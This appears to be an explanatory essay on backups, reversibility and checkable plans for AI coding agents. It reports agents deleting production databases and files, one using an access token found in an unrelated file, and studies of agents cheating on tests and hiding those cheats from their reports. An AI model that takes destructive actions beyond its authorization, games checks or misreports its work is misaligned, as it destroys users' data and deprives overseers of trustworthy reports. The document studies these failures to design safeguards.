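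The daily backup sent an email when it failed, but according to a blog post by Voss, a change to the company's email security caused the receiving server to reject these messages for months. Nobody noticed, because there would also have been no failure messages in the inbox if the backups had been working. A message after every successful restore test would be safer, since the staff could investigate whenever one didn't arrive. GitLab's current disaster recovery policy covers how the company validates its backups and tests restoring them.

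### Backups that disappear with the data

A backup can be complete, recent and quick to restore, and still fail because one mistake destroys it along with the original. This happened to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate set-up for trying out changes. The agent met a problem with a password or key and tried to solve it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the company's cloud provider, Railway.

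The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete disks. One command to Railway deleted the live database, and Railway didn't ask for confirmation. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so the command deleted them too. The whole episode took nine seconds, and the newest backup that Crane could reach was three months old.

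*An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Car rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane helped them reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane later confirmed that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware reported that the recovery was apparently complete. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site, and that the agent's command had only made the customer's own backups "look unavailable". Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

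The two accounts disagree about how much the command destroyed, but in both the recovery was late. Crane had no usable recent backup on the Saturday morning when customers needed one, and after 30 hours Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. A copy that the owner doesn't know about and can't restore without the provider's help is a poor basis for planning a recovery time.

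Railway let customers undo a deletion only if they had made it in the dashboard, the web page where people manage their disks by hand. Deletions made there took effect after 48 hours, but those made by a program were immediate. An employee explained this in *Postgress volume lost* to a customer whose volume had disappeared on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions by programs would now have the same 48-hour delay. The delay would have let PocketOS cancel this deletion within minutes, but it wouldn't help a company that discovers a loss after three days.

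Copies on the same computer are exposed in a similar way. In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files while rebuilding a test copy of them. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the test copy contained 614 folders that were links to the live ones, and the agent followed those links when it cleared out the copy. The deletion also removed the history stored by Git, the tool that records earlier versions of a project's files, so Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. Nobody has independently verified the report, but the mechanism is plausible. Comparing two folders isn't enough to establish that one is a separate copy of the other, because the comparison will always succeed if both names lead to the same files.

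### A copy the agent could not reach

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and the current syllabus. Baude came back from lunch to a message from the agent. According to PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), the agent admitted the mistake and said the files could not be restored. A copy that the agent had no access to saved the notes.

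Baude restored the notes from the version history in Dropbox, an online storage service. Dropbox syncs the files on a computer with a copy online, so deleting a file in one place normally deletes it in the other, but the version history keeps deleted files for a limited time. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, stresses that the agent could not access this history. The agent's message may have been accurate about the files it could see, but it was wrong about what Baude could recover.

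Whether the same access can delete every copy matters more than the number of copies. PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as its database, and one token could delete that volume. Grigorev's `terraform destroy` command deleted the course platform's database and automatic backups, but not a snapshot on Amazon's side. Copying a table to another table in the same database is a common shortcut that offers even less protection. Agents often deleted such copies in the trials by Kaya and colleagues.

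### Classes of reversibility

After an agent makes a mistake, people often want to undo one action or to roll back, which means returning the system to an earlier state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes sorting an agent's actions into five classes before the agent takes them. The examples below are for the billing system.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
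|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Read an invoice | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there | Edit a private settings file after saving a copy | Act, then report it |
| R2, compensable | A further step, at a known and limited cost, gives an acceptable result | Make a booking that has a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
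| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person or unlimited effort | Lock a colleague out of the ledger | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can take it back | Email an invoice to a customer | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone has a full record of the earlier state, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS agent's action met none of these conditions because the agent had saved nothing, it could not restore the volume, and the rental firms were already working without their records.

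Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that AI agents can use, such as commands for reading files or sending messages. They put 333 in R0, the class for tools that change nothing, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, the irreversible class. R4 thus holds more than half of the 203 tools that can change something. The labels are drafts, based on each tool's broadest effect unless a rule covers a safer use.

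The labels are also open to dispute. Sufi reviewed a sample that included all 31 tools in R1 and moved 30 of them to riskier classes. Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI system had suggested, so the review doesn't settle which labels are right, but it does suggest that people can easily disagree about what counts as restorable. For example, they may disagree about whether an otherwise reversible edit can be undone if it automatically notifies a colleague.

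### When a rollback erases later work

Even an exact restoration can do damage. Suppose an agent enters a wrong tax rate in the billing database at 10:05 and a customer pays a bill at 10:30. If the company notices the error at 11:00 and restores the database to its 10:00 state, it removes both the wrong rate and the record of the payment.

Let D be the data at 10:00, a the agent's change and w the work that other people did afterwards. The database now contains w(a(D)). Restoring the snapshot gives D, but the company wants

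w(D)

which is the data as they would be if the agent had done nothing and everyone else had carried on. The usual test of a backup, that the restored data equal the original, would pass here even though a payment has gone missing.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. The first restores the whole saved file. The second restores it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third is a three-way merge, which compares the saved file, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's edit. Each result in the table was the same for all four test files.

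| Later change by somebody else | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed |
| In another paragraph | Later work lost | Nothing restored, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work lost | Nothing restored, later work kept | Nothing restored, later work kept |

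In the last row, no program can work out w(D) safely. If a customer paid €132.00 because the agent's tax rate was wrong, a person has to decide whether to refund the difference, so the second and third methods stop and leave the decision to them.

Databases gave similar results. In one trial, an agent created a table in SQLite, and another user then added a row to it. Removing the table returned the database to its exact original state but also deleted the user's row. A more careful method saved the old value before the agent updated a record and put it back only if the record still contained the agent's value. It restored the right value when someone had changed a different record and did nothing when someone had changed the same one.

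The trials also found cases where undo commands that normally work did not. In Git, a soft reset cancels the latest commit and keeps the files as they are. It worked for ordinary commits, even when some edits were not ready to save. But when the commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset didn't restore Git's record that a merge was in progress. If someone then commits the files again, Git creates an ordinary commit, and the project's history no longer shows that the two lines were joined.

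The same command targeted the latest commit, so when a colleague had committed after the agent, it removed the colleague's commit from the history instead of the agent's. The colleague's work wasn't lost, because the file was still on the disk.

Some results depended on software that the agent doesn't control. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved text in a simple form and reopened it, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three. A single label for "close tab" would therefore be wrong in some browsers.

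All these tests used small artificial files and databases, and none had two people making changes at the same time. The tests can disprove a claim that a command can always be undone, but they can't show how often rollbacks go wrong in ordinary work.

### Messages, payments and repeated actions

Restoring data also doesn't undo effects outside the data. If the billing module emails 500 wrong invoices, a rollback can restore the correct amounts, but the customers have still read the emails. Similarly, somebody may copy a message from a website before it is deleted. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put deliberate messages to outsiders in R4 even when the sender can delete them.

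A rollback can create a new fault. The restored database no longer contains the record that the invoices went out, so the module may send them again. PocketOS had a milder version of this problem while running on a three-month-old backup. Newer customers were missing from its database, but the payment company Stripe still had them on file and kept billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. Whoever restores a system therefore needs to compare it with the outside services it works with, as well as with its own earlier state.

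*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) deals with the same danger in agents that stop halfway through a job. If a payment command fails without a clear reply, the payment may still have gone through, so retrying could charge the customer twice. Retrying is usually harmless if the agent was only reading a file.

### Designing agents for recovery

In Zhang and Liu's design, a recovering agent has to choose a saved state and a next step, and a set of rules must allow the combination. If the rules allow none, the agent stops or asks a person. Their example is an agent editing a document. It saves version A, which passes a required check, and later version B, which fails it. Then a tool breaks. The design resumes from A, provided A's approval is still valid, whereas many systems would resume from B, the newest version.

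They ran small tests with files in which an agent could restore the wrong version perfectly, repair it and still end up with a valid document. A test of the result alone would miss the bad choice. That choice doesn't matter if the final check covers everything people care about, but the wrong version may have brought in a fault that the check doesn't cover. The tests supplied the rules and the verdict on each version, so they show that a system can follow such rules, but not whether an agent could judge the versions itself.

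In Waghmare and Sufi's design, an agent can treat an edit as restorable only if the surrounding system has confirmed, before the edit, that it saved the existing state. If saving fails, the edit goes back to its riskier class, and in the file tests the agent then made no edit. This guards against failures like GitLab's, where a backup was scheduled but didn't exist. However, the confirmation doesn't prove that the saved state is complete or that a restore will work.

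Asking permission for risky actions also interrupts the user. To estimate how often, Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing 1,209 ordinary tasks. The rules would have caused 1,904 interruptions, compared with 1,895 under a simpler rule of asking before every change. Saving a copy first would have avoided just one of those interruptions, because only one eligible file edit met the conditions. Knowing which actions were reversible therefore hardly reduced the number of questions in these tasks. It might reduce them much more in work that is mostly editing private files.

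### Backups that nobody has tested

None of the studies discussed here measured how often coding agents report a backup that nobody has tried to restore. Waghmare and Sufi tested undo methods, not agents' claims about them. The missing damage reports in the trials by Kaya and colleagues are a reason for caution, but a missing report differs from a false claim about a backup.

Researchers could collect sessions in which an agent reported making a backup and count how many included a restore test. They could then restore every copy on an empty server and compare the result with the data at the time of the backup. The count would show how often agents check their work, and the comparison would show how often an unchecked claim is wrong. The comparison matters more to someone who has just lost a database, since many untested backups probably do work. GitLab's staff couldn't tell that their backups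 had failed until they opened the files.

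## Writing AI plans with verbs that can be checked

GitLab's staff had scheduled backups and assumed that they worked. A plan for a coding agent can lead to the same mistake. If one step is "back up the database", the agent may stop when the backup command ends, while the person who approved the plan expects a restorable copy. One remedy is to write plans with a fixed list of verbs and give each verb a test for whether the step succeeded.

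For every step, the planner, who may be a person or an AI model, would do the following:

1. Choose a verb from the list. If none fits, split the step or send it to a person for review.
2. State the precondition, which must be true before the step starts.
3. Define the observable interface, O.
4. Write the change check, which fails if nobody has done the work.
5. Write the preservation check, which compares O before and after.
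6. Decide what happens if a check fails. The agent might undo the step, stop or ask someone.
7. Let the agent carry out the step, then run both checks. The next step starts only if both pass.

Items 2 to 6 come before any work because an agent that defines O afterwards could leave out whatever it has changed. The checks should also run somewhere the agent can't edit them.

### Format, copy and move

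Some verbs are easier to check than refactor, migrate and back up. Formatting code means changing only its layout, such as spaces and line breaks. A computer parses code into a tree that shows which instructions belong inside which others, and formatting should leave this tree unchanged. By default, Black, a popular Python formatter, compares the trees from before and after formatting. Python uses indentation to group instructions, so a small spacing error can change what the code does. If a formatter moved the last line of `amount_due` four spaces to the right, Python would run that line only for members, and other customers would get no amount.

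If the trees match, the two files behave the same on every input, except in unusual cases such as a program that prints its own line numbers. But Python's standard tree leaves out comments, so a formatter could delete them all and still pass the check. A planner who wants to keep the comments has to include them in O.

When an agent copies a file, it should preserve the file's contents. It can check this by comparing the content hashes of the original and the copy. A content hash is a checksum long enough that two different files practically never share one. For a move, the agent has to compute the original's hash first, because afterwards there is no original to compare. To confirm that the move happened, it checks that the file is gone from its old location. The hash doesn't cover the file's name or permissions. Moving source code also needs the checks for refactoring, since other files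 may refer to the old location.

Two paths with matching hashes may lead to the same file. According to Cross, the agent that deleted 48,218 working files through linked folders had been explicitly told to modify only a test copy. The instruction named the right thing to preserve, but it depended on the copy being separate from the original, which it wasn't. Changing a dummy file in the copy and checking for the same change in the original would have revealed this, provided the dummy was in one of the linked folders.

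### Commands that can run twice

An agent may repeat a command because the first reply never arrived. This is harmless if the command is idempotent, meaning that running it twice leaves the system in the same state as running it once:

f(f(x)) = f(x)

A command is idempotent if running it twice has the same effect as running it once. "Set the tax rate to 20%" is idempotent, but "raise the tax rate by one percentage point" is not. A command that adds a line to a settings file will add it again on the second run unless it first checks whether the line is there. To test a configuration command, a programmer can run it twice on a test system and compare the system's state after each run.

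An idempotent command can still do a lot of damage. `terraform destroy` is idempotent because a second run has nothing left to delete. A plan that uses the verb "configure" therefore also needs a check that every setting the command should leave alone is unchanged.

HTTP, the standard for requests on the web, defines "safe" and "idempotent" as separate properties of a request method. A method is safe if the sender is asking only to read something, even if the server logs the visit. It is idempotent if several identical requests are meant to have the same effect as one.

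| Method | Safe | Idempotent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | Yes | Yes | Read invoice 4711 |
| PUT | No | Yes | Replace a customer's address |
| DELETE | No | Yes | Delete invoice 4711 |
| POST | No | Not guaranteed | Make a payment |

A second DELETE may get the reply "not found", but the invoice is gone either way. Repeating a PUT can still go wrong if a colleague corrects the address between the two requests, because the second request will overwrite the correction.

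The standard defines how these methods should work, but a service may not follow it. A badly written one could delete an invoice in response to a GET request, so the method's name is only partial evidence that a request is harmless.

### Where the idea comes from

Planning programs have described actions in this way for decades. In 1971, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson created STRIPS, a planner for which each action has a list of preconditions and a list of effects. The effects are the facts that the action makes true (A) and those it makes false (D). If s is the set of facts that are true beforehand, the new set is

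s′ = (s − D) ∪ A

Drew McDermott and colleagues developed PDDL, a common notation for such problems, in 1998. The migration of a customer database might look like this in PDDL:

```
(:action migrate-schema
  :parameters (?db)
  :precondition (and (old-schema ?db) (restore-tested ?db))
  :effect (and (new-schema ?db) (not (old-schema ?db))))
```

If the goal is a database with the new schema, the planner has to find an action that makes `restore-tested` true. It will therefore put a backup and a restore test before the migration, even if no one specifies that order.

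STRIPS handles the frame problem by assuming that any fact an action doesn't mention stays true. But in real software, a migration can erase customers' phone numbers even if its description mentions only their names. A preservation check tests whether the data that the description doesn't mention has survived. The fact `restore-tested` would also stay true until an action made it false, although the backup becomes less useful with each new order. Every action that changes customer data would therefore have to make `restore-tested` false.

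*Contract2Tool* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) applies the same idea to the tools that AI agents use. A tool normally comes with a schema that explains how to call it. *Contract2Tool* adds a contract that lists what the tool needs and produces. An AI model wrote the contracts from documentation and records of earlier runs, and software used them to show the agent only the tools it needed next. Agents completed 98% of 102 test tasks with these contracts and 99% with contracts written by people, so planners may not have to write every contract by hand. But the tools were artificial, and the contracts listed each tool's effects but not what it must leave alone.

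The programming counterpart is design by contract, which Bertrand Meyer developed in the 1980s for the language Eiffel. The code that calls a function must meet the function's precondition, and the function must meet its own postcondition. Eiffel can check both while the program runs, and its keyword `old` refers to a value as it was when the function started. For example, the postcondition `customer_count = old customer_count` checks that the function preserves the number of customers.

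Meyer's division of responsibility also helps locate the fault when a plan fails. If a step's precondition is false, the fault lies in an earlier step or in the plan. If the precondition is true but the preservation check fails, the fault lies in the step or in the check. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes an expected contract, which the work requires, from an implemented contract, which the code enforces. A plan that calls for a restore test has only an expected contract until a program prevents the migration from starting without that test.

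### A four-step plan

Suppose a company stores each customer's full name in one column and wants separate columns for first and last names. Other programs get customer details from a web service, which will have to read the new columns. An agent does the work overnight, while people can look up customer details but not change them.

| Step | Precondition | O | Change check | Preservation check | If a check fails |
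|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up the customer database | Nobody can change customer details | Every record | A copy exists where the agent can't delete it | A database rebuilt from the copy matches the original | Stop |
| 2. Migrate its schema | The restore test passed | Every customer's details | The new columns contain names | Joining the two names gives the old full name, and all other details match | Remove the new columns, or restore the backup if old data have changed |
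| 3. Refactor the service | Step 2 passed | Replies to 2,000 recorded requests | The code reads the new columns and not the old one | Both versions give the same replies | Discard the edit |
| 4. Format the code | Step 3 passed | The parsed program and its comments | The formatter finds nothing left to change | The tree and comments match | Discard the edit |

The migration adds columns and leaves the old one in place, so the service keeps working between steps 2 and 3. Removing the old column would destroy data, so it belongs in a later plan.

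Step 2 depends on the restore test, not just on the backup command. Hoare's 1969 paper has a rule for linking two steps:

if P {Q₁} R₁ and R₁ {Q₂} R₂, then P {Q₁; Q₂} R₂

In this plan, Q₁ is the backup, Q₂ is the migration and R₁ is the statement "we can restore the current data". Only the restore test gives evidence that R₁ is true. A backup file of a few bytes, like GitLab's, would fail this test and stop the plan while the original data were still intact.

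The promise is still pending between the backup and the restore test. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes contracts that can represent this state. After an event creates an obligation, the contract stays "active" until a later event fulfills it. In this plan, finishing the backup would create an obligation to test it, and the migration could not begin until that obligation was fulfilled.

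R₁ refers to the current data, so nobody may change customer details during the work. If people kept editing during a three-hour restore test, the backup would be three hours out of date when the migration began. A company that can't stop changes for that long would need to record them separately so they could be added to a restored copy.

The check in step 2 will probably find awkward cases. A customer listed as "Lufthansa", for example, has no last name, so joining the two parts with a space gives "Lufthansa" followed by a space. The company can correct the joining rule or decide that extra spaces don't matter. A person should make that choice, because an agent that can redefine O after a failure can make any check pass.

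### Splitting "refactor and fix"

Suppose that the service also returns "Jos?" for customers called José, and somebody writes step 3 as "refactor the service and fix the accents". No single preservation check fits both parts, so the planner divides the step:

- **Refactor the service.** All 2,000 replies stay the same, including the ones that say "Jos?".
- **Fix the accents.** The 60 replies that contain accented names change, and the other 1,940 stay the same.

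If E is the set of requests that the fix is supposed to affect, the second check is

Oᵢ(after) = Oᵢ(before) for every request i outside E

For the 60 requests in E, a program can replace each name in the old reply with the correct name from the database and compare the result with the new reply. The planner has to define E before the fix, because otherwise someone could add any unexpected difference to E afterwards.

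Splitting the step also makes failure cheaper. If the fix goes wrong, the company can discard it and keep the refactoring.

### Plans with enforced contracts

The closest test of this procedure involved customer service and office work, not code repositories. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each tool has a precondition and a postcondition, and company policies become formal rules about the order of an agent's actions. The agent writes its plan in a small programming language, and a verifier tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules. While the agent works, a monitor blocks any action that would break a rule, and the agent can see from the plan what it could do instead.

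In one example, a plan for canceling a flight booking checks how old the booking is but not whether the passenger has already flown. The verifier rejects the plan before the agent acts on the booking. If the rules required a restore test, the verifier would also reject a plan that migrated a database without one.

The researchers tested the system on 50 airline tasks, adding its parts one at a time. Sub-plans are ready-made procedures, such as one for refunds, that the agent can combine.

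| What the agent used | GPT-5.4-mini: rule violations | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed without a violation | Gemini 3 Flash: rule violations | Gemini 3 Flash: tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Plus verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Plus sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| Plus the monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plans alone made little difference, because the agents could depart from them and some plans were only partly verified. Most of the improvement came when the monitor began to block actions. The zero violation counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the monitor enforced the same rules used to count violations. The number of completed tasks is better evidence, because an agent can also avoid violations by doing nothing.

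The full test had 207 tasks and four models. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% under the best rival method. It did much worse on 43 tasks involving files, documents and computer commands, which are closer to software work, completing 18.6% with Soteria. Without any enforcement, it completed 30.2% of these tasks, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule.

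One rule for those tasks required the agent to read a file back after writing it, much as a restore test follows a backup. A guard that only checks each action as it happens can block a forbidden write, but it can't make the agent read the file later. Soteria checks that every successful path through the plan includes that read, and looks for required actions that are still undone at the end.

### Work that has to change behavior

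Most useful programming work changes what software does. A plan made only of preservation verbs could not add support for a new currency, for example.

Adding a feature should also preserve existing behavior. "Add payments in yen" should leave every payment in euros as it was, and a program can check that by running the old and new versions on old orders. A new test that fails before the work and passes afterwards can check the change itself. But somebody still has to decide what a correct yen payment is, and the old version can't supply the answer, so for the new part of the work "add" is little easier to check than "improve".

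A change can preserve what it is supposed to and still be undesirable. An agent could copy the customer database to a public website, and the copy's hash would match the original's. It could reformat 10,000 files without changing what any of them does, and leave colleagues with conflicting edits to sort out. A GET request counts as safe in HTTP because it isn't meant to change anything on the server, even if it reads somebody's medical record.

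The precondition therefore has to include permission, and a person still has to judge whether the step is worth doing. Supporters of fixed verbs can reply that automatic checks leave reviewers more time for that judgment, but reviewers may skip the judgment when they see that the checks have passed.

### The wrong verb on a step

A label such as "refactor" can make a reviewer less careful, and agents sometimes omit significant changes when they describe refactorings. An inaccurate verb could therefore do more harm than a vague one if reviewers learn to trust the verbs in a plan.

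The verb should select the check instead of replacing it. If an agent labels a change to the tax calculation as "format", software compares the code's syntax trees before and after the change and rejects the change. *ToolContractGate* (2026) describes a related check on agents' requests. It catches a request that cites the contract for creating a support ticket but names the action that closes one. It also links each contract to a particular version of the tool's specification, because a tool can change after someone has approved its name.

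This catches labels that promise too much, but not an agent that calls a refactoring a "fix" to get a looser check. The planner should therefore choose the verb, and an agent should have to ask before switching to one with a weaker promise.

### Agents that tamper with tests

An agent can pass a check without keeping the promise. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes several ways to do this: changing the tests or their expected answers, changing the software that runs the tests, and writing code that works only for the tested cases. In the four-step plan, an agent using the third method might store the 2,000 recorded replies and return them on request.

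*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this behavior by giving agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks based on real projects, even though its instructions told it to stop if the tests were wrong. When agents could end a task by flagging it for a person, the rate fell to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. These results are a good reason to plan a response to failure, since an agent with an acceptable way to stop has less reason to cheat.

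Newer models vary a lot in how often they cheat. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) used smaller tasks of the same kind and found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of them, Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. Every cheat was code written to fit the faulty test, and no agent left an edited test behind. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents admitted all 55 cheats. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52. A plan could therefore end each step with a direct question about special cases, although a later model might not answer honestly.

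In a related test, OpenAI checked whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

Impossible tests are extreme, but a planner can create one by accident. For example, if O includes the time of day, no honest refactoring will pass, and the agent will face the same choice as in these experiments.

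Tampering is harder to find in everyday work. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests involving agents with 95,759 that showed no sign of them, all in Java projects. Within the same project, pull requests involving agents modified and deleted existing tests less often. Among modified tests, 0.79% lost all their own assertions (the lines that compare results) when agents were involved, compared with 0.49% otherwise. These losses were concentrated in a few projects, and some may have been harmless reorganization. The researchers conclude that their data don't settle whether agents weaken tests more often than people do.

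When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write code to fit them. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent read one set of recorded requests and keep another set hidden for the final check.

An agent can also leave the tests unchanged and choose an O that is too narrow. Existing test suites are often too narrow already. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents changed in Java projects and only 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines, so "all tests pass" would be almost worthless as a preservation check for those pull requests. The planner can require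 the check to run every changed line and can confirm that it detects a deliberately planted fault.

### The cost of checking

Checks take time and money. On the airline tasks, Soteria raised the average cost of a task with Opus 4.6 from 32 to 80 cents, partly because it made a new plan after every message from the customer. On the file and document tasks, which needed only one plan each, it lowered the cost from 97 to 43 cents. Writing the rules also took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks, and the researchers later had to correct some rules and add missing ones.

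A check is worth running if

c < p × q × L

where c is its cost, p is the chance that the step breaks its promise, q is the chance that the check notices, and L is the loss that noticing would prevent. Suppose a restore test costs €200, would notice 80% of bad backups and could prevent a loss of €500,000. It pays for itself if at least one backup in 2,000 is bad and the company will need to restore it. Comparing two parsed trees takes seconds, so it is worth doing even when a failure would cost little. The hard part is estimating p, because nobody has good figures for most steps.

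The formula also suggests that planners shouldn't check every step equally. A restore test before each small edit would waste hours, but one before a migration could save the company's records.

### Whether the verb itself reduces harm

No study discussed here measured whether the choice of verb reduces harm. The study by He and colleagues varied the planning, verification and enforcement around an agent, but not the verbs in its plan. The study's results support enforced contracts, which could work just as well on a step called "improve" if it had the same checks.

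Experiments on other wording show that a few words can matter. Ghosh reports that adding one sentence telling Sonnet 5.5 not to write special cases for tests cut its cheats from 22 to 1 on the same 60 tasks. In one experiment by Zhong and colleagues, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. But these instructions explicitly stated what the agent should not do, while "refactor" only implies it, and the agent may have learned the looser meaning many programmers use.

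Telling an agent to follow a careful procedure can also backfire. In an experiment on 100 programming tasks described by Liang and colleagues, telling a fairly small model to work test-first raised the share of previously passing tests it broke from 6.08% to 9.94%. When the model was also told which tests its edits might affect, that share fell to 1.82%. The model solved about the same number of tasks in all three conditions, and the share of tasks with at least one broken test did not fall in the same way.

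To isolate the effect of the verb, researchers could give the same agent the same restructuring tasks under four conditions:

| | No enforced checks | Enforced checks |
|---|---|---|
| "Improve the billing module" | Vague verb alone | Vague verb with checks |
| "Refactor the billing module" | Strict verb alone | Strict verb with checks |

They would then compare the old and new versions on inputs the agent had never seen. The difference between the rows would show the effect of the verb, and the difference between the columns the effect of enforcement. They would also have to count how often the agent did the restructuring at all.
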